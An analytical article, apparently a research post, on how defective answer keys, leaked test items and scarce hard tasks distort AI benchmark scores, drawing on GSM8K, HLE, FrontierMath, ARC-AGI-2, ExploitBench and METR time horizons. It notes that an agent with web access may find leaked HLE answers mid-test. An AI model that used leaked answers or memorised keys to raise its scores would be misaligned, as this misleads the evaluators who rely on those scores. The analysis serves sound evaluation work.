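On GSM8K, the cleaning removed 4.9 errors per model, so the models had been matching the reference answer on about 22 of the 27 faulty questions. This match rate m is much higher than on HLE, where models had matched 8% to 20% of the reference answers on questions that later needed changes. The difference is probably because HLE's screening removed most of the faulty questions on which models would have earned the point. A given share of defects therefore lowers scores more on a screened benchmark.

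The paper's introduction puts the share of faulty GSM8K questions at 5%, but the paper's own counts give 9%. Even the higher figure leaves out faulty questions on which every model's answer matched the reference answer. These questions don't lower the maximum score, but they may give models undeserved credit.

About half of the GSM8K errors and nearly all of the Winograd errors remained after the cleaning, so blaming the whole gap on label noise would have hidden real weaknesses. One of the remaining errors led Vendrow and colleagues to ask models which of two events happened second. Three models named the first event more than 85% of the time, whereas random guessing would have named it half the time.

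The better-known models of the time mostly scored highest after the cleaning, but the order varied by subject. OpenAI's o1 models and DeepSeek-R1 did best at maths, while a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on Winograd. The paper ranks models only on the cleaned questions, so it doesn't show whether the cleaning changed their order.

### Four score histories

Four benchmarks that once looked very hard have since taken different paths:

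| Benchmark | Early score | Recent score |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | about 39%, GPT-4, November 2023 | 96.0%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| FrontierMath | under 2%, several models, November 2024 (original problems) | 87%, Claude Fable 5, mid-2026 (Tiers 1–3, corrected version) |
| HLE | 2.7% to 13.4%, several models, 2025 (no tools) | 65.0%, Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 (with tools) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6%, Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025 | 95.0%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

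The recent scores come from OpenAI, except the FrontierMath score, which The Decoder reports from Epoch AI's tests. Vendrow and colleagues list the early GPQA figure for the benchmark's release but don't say which set of GPQA questions it refers to. The early ARC-AGI-2 figure comes from ARC Prize's results for 2025, the year the benchmark came out.

Later models' scores on GPQA Diamond rose almost to the maximum, as expected if the early low scores reflected real difficulty. Defects in the test therefore can't have caused more than a few points of the early shortfall, unless the later models memorised the answer key. The rise also fits separate evidence that expertise raises people's scores on these questions.

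FrontierMath supports the same conclusion even more strongly, at least for the corrected problems. Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, or 40 of 41 private problems, so at most one problem could have a reference answer that a correct solution would fail to match. OpenAI's access to some of the problems probably doesn't explain most of the rise, because Epoch AI says only OpenAI has that access, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 still scored 88% on Tier 4.

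Fable 5 did about as well on Tier 4 as on Tiers 1–3, although Tier 4 is supposed to be much harder. Tier 4 has only 41 problems, so it could really be ten points harder for the model without the scores showing it. Problems that are hard for people may also not be the ones that are hard for models, or some of the roughly 37 problems that Fable 5 missed in Tiers 1–3 may still have faults. An auditor with limited time should start with those missed problems that mathematicians rated easiest.

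HLE scores seem to be approaching a ceiling. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* lists 64.7% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 64.5% for Anthropic's next release in June. Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% in September, a difference smaller than the standard error of about one point. Meanwhile, the best score on corrected FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from around 75% to 98%.

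Known defects probably don't explain the whole stall. If 26% of HLE's questions are defective and models get credit on a fifth of those, the highest attainable score is about 79%. With 15% to 30% defective, it ranges from 88% down to 76%. The best models are still at least ten points below that, so some questions may be too hard for them, or there may be more defects than the audits counted. Reading the questions that all the leading models miss would help show which.

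Tool use affects how recent scores compare with those at launch. Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% in its own run, about eight points below the 63.8% that OpenAI lists for the same model with tools. Most of the improvement since 2025 therefore doesn't depend on tools.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose too high for defects in the test to have caused most of the earlier failures, but it is less clear which ability improved. In late 2025, ARC Prize's best verified result from a commercial model alone was 37.6%, while a system that used Gemini 3 Pro with an added procedure for refining its answers reached 54%. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that the company Poetiq later got 75% with a similar system built on GPT-5.2, and that an observer doubted whether the approach would transfer to other problems. The same doubt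 applies to a model that has practised on thousands of similar puzzles, even if it has never seen the test items.

The Decoder gives 60% as the average score for human test takers on ARC-AGI-2, but the benchmark also has a published human score of 100%. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, the 100% means only that at least two people solved each task or part of it. A model that scores 95% is therefore well above the average test taker, even though its score is below the published 100%.

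### When scores rise for another reason

Models can score higher without getting better at the intended capability, most obviously when the items have leaked into their training data. Zoom also warns on its leaderboard that search engines have indexed copies of HLE's questions and papers about them, so an agent with web access may find the answers during the test.

Leaked answers can raise a score above the maximum attainable by answering correctly. With 26% of HLE's questions defective, a model would have to match the key on at least 81% of those questions to score 95%. Knowing more chemistry wouldn't help it do that, because the key is wrong on those questions, but memorising the key would.

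New items of the same kind are the best check. ExploitBench tests whether models can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that models had seen material about the older vulnerabilities, so it made a second set from ones dated June to August 2026:

| Model | ExploitBench | Newer vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 39.0% |

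Both models did far worse on the new set. Some of the drop may be due to harder vulnerabilities, so the table doesn't measure the effect of exposure alone. Astra's advantage over Sol grew from 21.5 points to 33.5, so the improvement was probably real. But a reader who took the perfect score to mean that Astra could exploit almost any known vulnerability would have badly overestimated it.

### Fitting a curve to a whole benchmark

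To judge whether a score is rising in step with other tests, evaluators need a common scale. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index provides one, using a method from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It resembles item response theory but treats each benchmark as if it were a single item with partial credit:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. A benchmark whose items vary widely in difficulty has a gentle slope. The original analysis found the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. To fix the scale, it gave WinoGrande, an easy language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that the public index uses a more readable scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

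An invented benchmark with D = 2.5 and α = 4 shows how a defect would appear over time. The first three capabilities below are Ho and colleagues' estimates, and the last adds 0.55 units, the yearly progress they measured. The final column assumes a quarter of the items are defective and no model gets credit for them.

| Model | Capability | Score if all items are sound | Score if a quarter are defective |
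|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 5% | 4% |
| o1 | 2.28 | 29% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 65% | 48% |
| a year beyond GPT-5 | 3.20 | 94% | 71% |

At launch, scores on the two versions differ by one point, too little for anyone to tell the versions apart. Even GPT-5's 48% would look fine, because the software could fit it by estimating a slightly higher difficulty and a slightly gentler slope for the benchmark. But a curve fitted to the first three scores in the last column predicts about 85% for the next model, which scores only 71%. A shortfall that appears only among the strongest models is a good reason to audit the answer key.

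Some poor fits to the curve probably have causes other than defects in the benchmark. On GeoBench, which uses images, Google's models did better than the curve predicted and several of Anthropic's did worse. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its prediction and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell short. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies have specialised. That seems more plausible than defects that happen to favour one company's models.

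The method is least reliable on the newest and hardest benchmarks. Most scores on them are near zero, where the curve is almost flat, and Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimate the difficulty of these tests. A good fit doesn't prove that a test is valid, since newer models may also be getting better at an irrelevant skill that the test requires.

Ho and colleagues also used the model to look for tuning to popular tests. They estimated capabilities separately from benchmarks on which leading developers had published scores and from benchmarks on which they hadn't. The first estimate was higher by 0.12 units, or about two to three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, so this isn't good evidence of tuning. But with only 9 benchmarks in one group and 10 in the other, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

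### Low scores as upper bounds

People also use low scores to argue that a model can't yet do something dangerous. For example, in its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report*, METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, tried to set an upper bound on what OpenAI's models might be able to do over the following six months. It then asked whether those capabilities would be enough to cause certain kinds of harm.

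Defects in a capability evaluation are dangerous when they make a model look less capable than it is. If a model fails all 20 tasks in a test, its true success rate could still be up to 14%. If ten of the tasks were impossible, only the other ten failures count as evidence, and the limit rises to 26%. A poor harness has a similar effect.

An upper bound also requires tasks that the model fails, and these are running out. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long tasks take human experts. METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the length of the task, and the 50% horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. In early 2026, METR estimated this horizon at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an upper 95% confidence limit of about 60 hours.

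The limit was so high because the model passed most of the tasks and few were long enough to make it fail. Suppose an agent's odds of success fall by 45% each time the length of a task doubles, and a test includes eight 16-hour tasks. An agent with a 12-hour horizon would pass 44% of such tasks on average, and one with a 60-hour horizon would pass 76%. Passing five of the eight would do little to distinguish the two horizons, since the chance of that result is 16% under the first and 20% under the second.

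Suppose the test also has eight 64-hour tasks and the agent passes only one. That result has a 35% chance if the agent's horizon is 12 hours and a 4% chance if it is 60 hours. A low score on longer tasks would therefore have been strong evidence against the 60-hour horizon. This is the best argument for hard benchmarks, provided that people have shown the tasks can be done.

Such tasks take a lot of work to make. Having two experts complete each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR measured how long humans took for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

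The central estimate is uncertain too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, mainly because the model had high scores, which seemed legitimate, on one set of tasks. Correcting for errors in the task lengths might reduce the horizons of leading models by about 30%, but METR could not rule out either no reduction or a 60% reduction. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results page in May 2026, it posted a notice there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

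*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post from September 2026, ran into the same problem when measuring what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 tests. To get a rough estimate, the researchers added ten imaginary tests with longer tasks and assumed Astra would score 0% on them, which lowered both the estimate and its upper limit. This is a reasonable way to see how much the estimate depends on harder tests, but the upper limit is then based partly on failures that nobody has observed.

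Even a sound upper bound applies only to the model tested, and it can go out of date quickly. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on FrontierMath Tier 4 in early 2026. Correcting for the faulty problems would have raised that score to at most 16%, if the model got no credit on them. By September, Astra had solved all but one of the problems in the corrected version.
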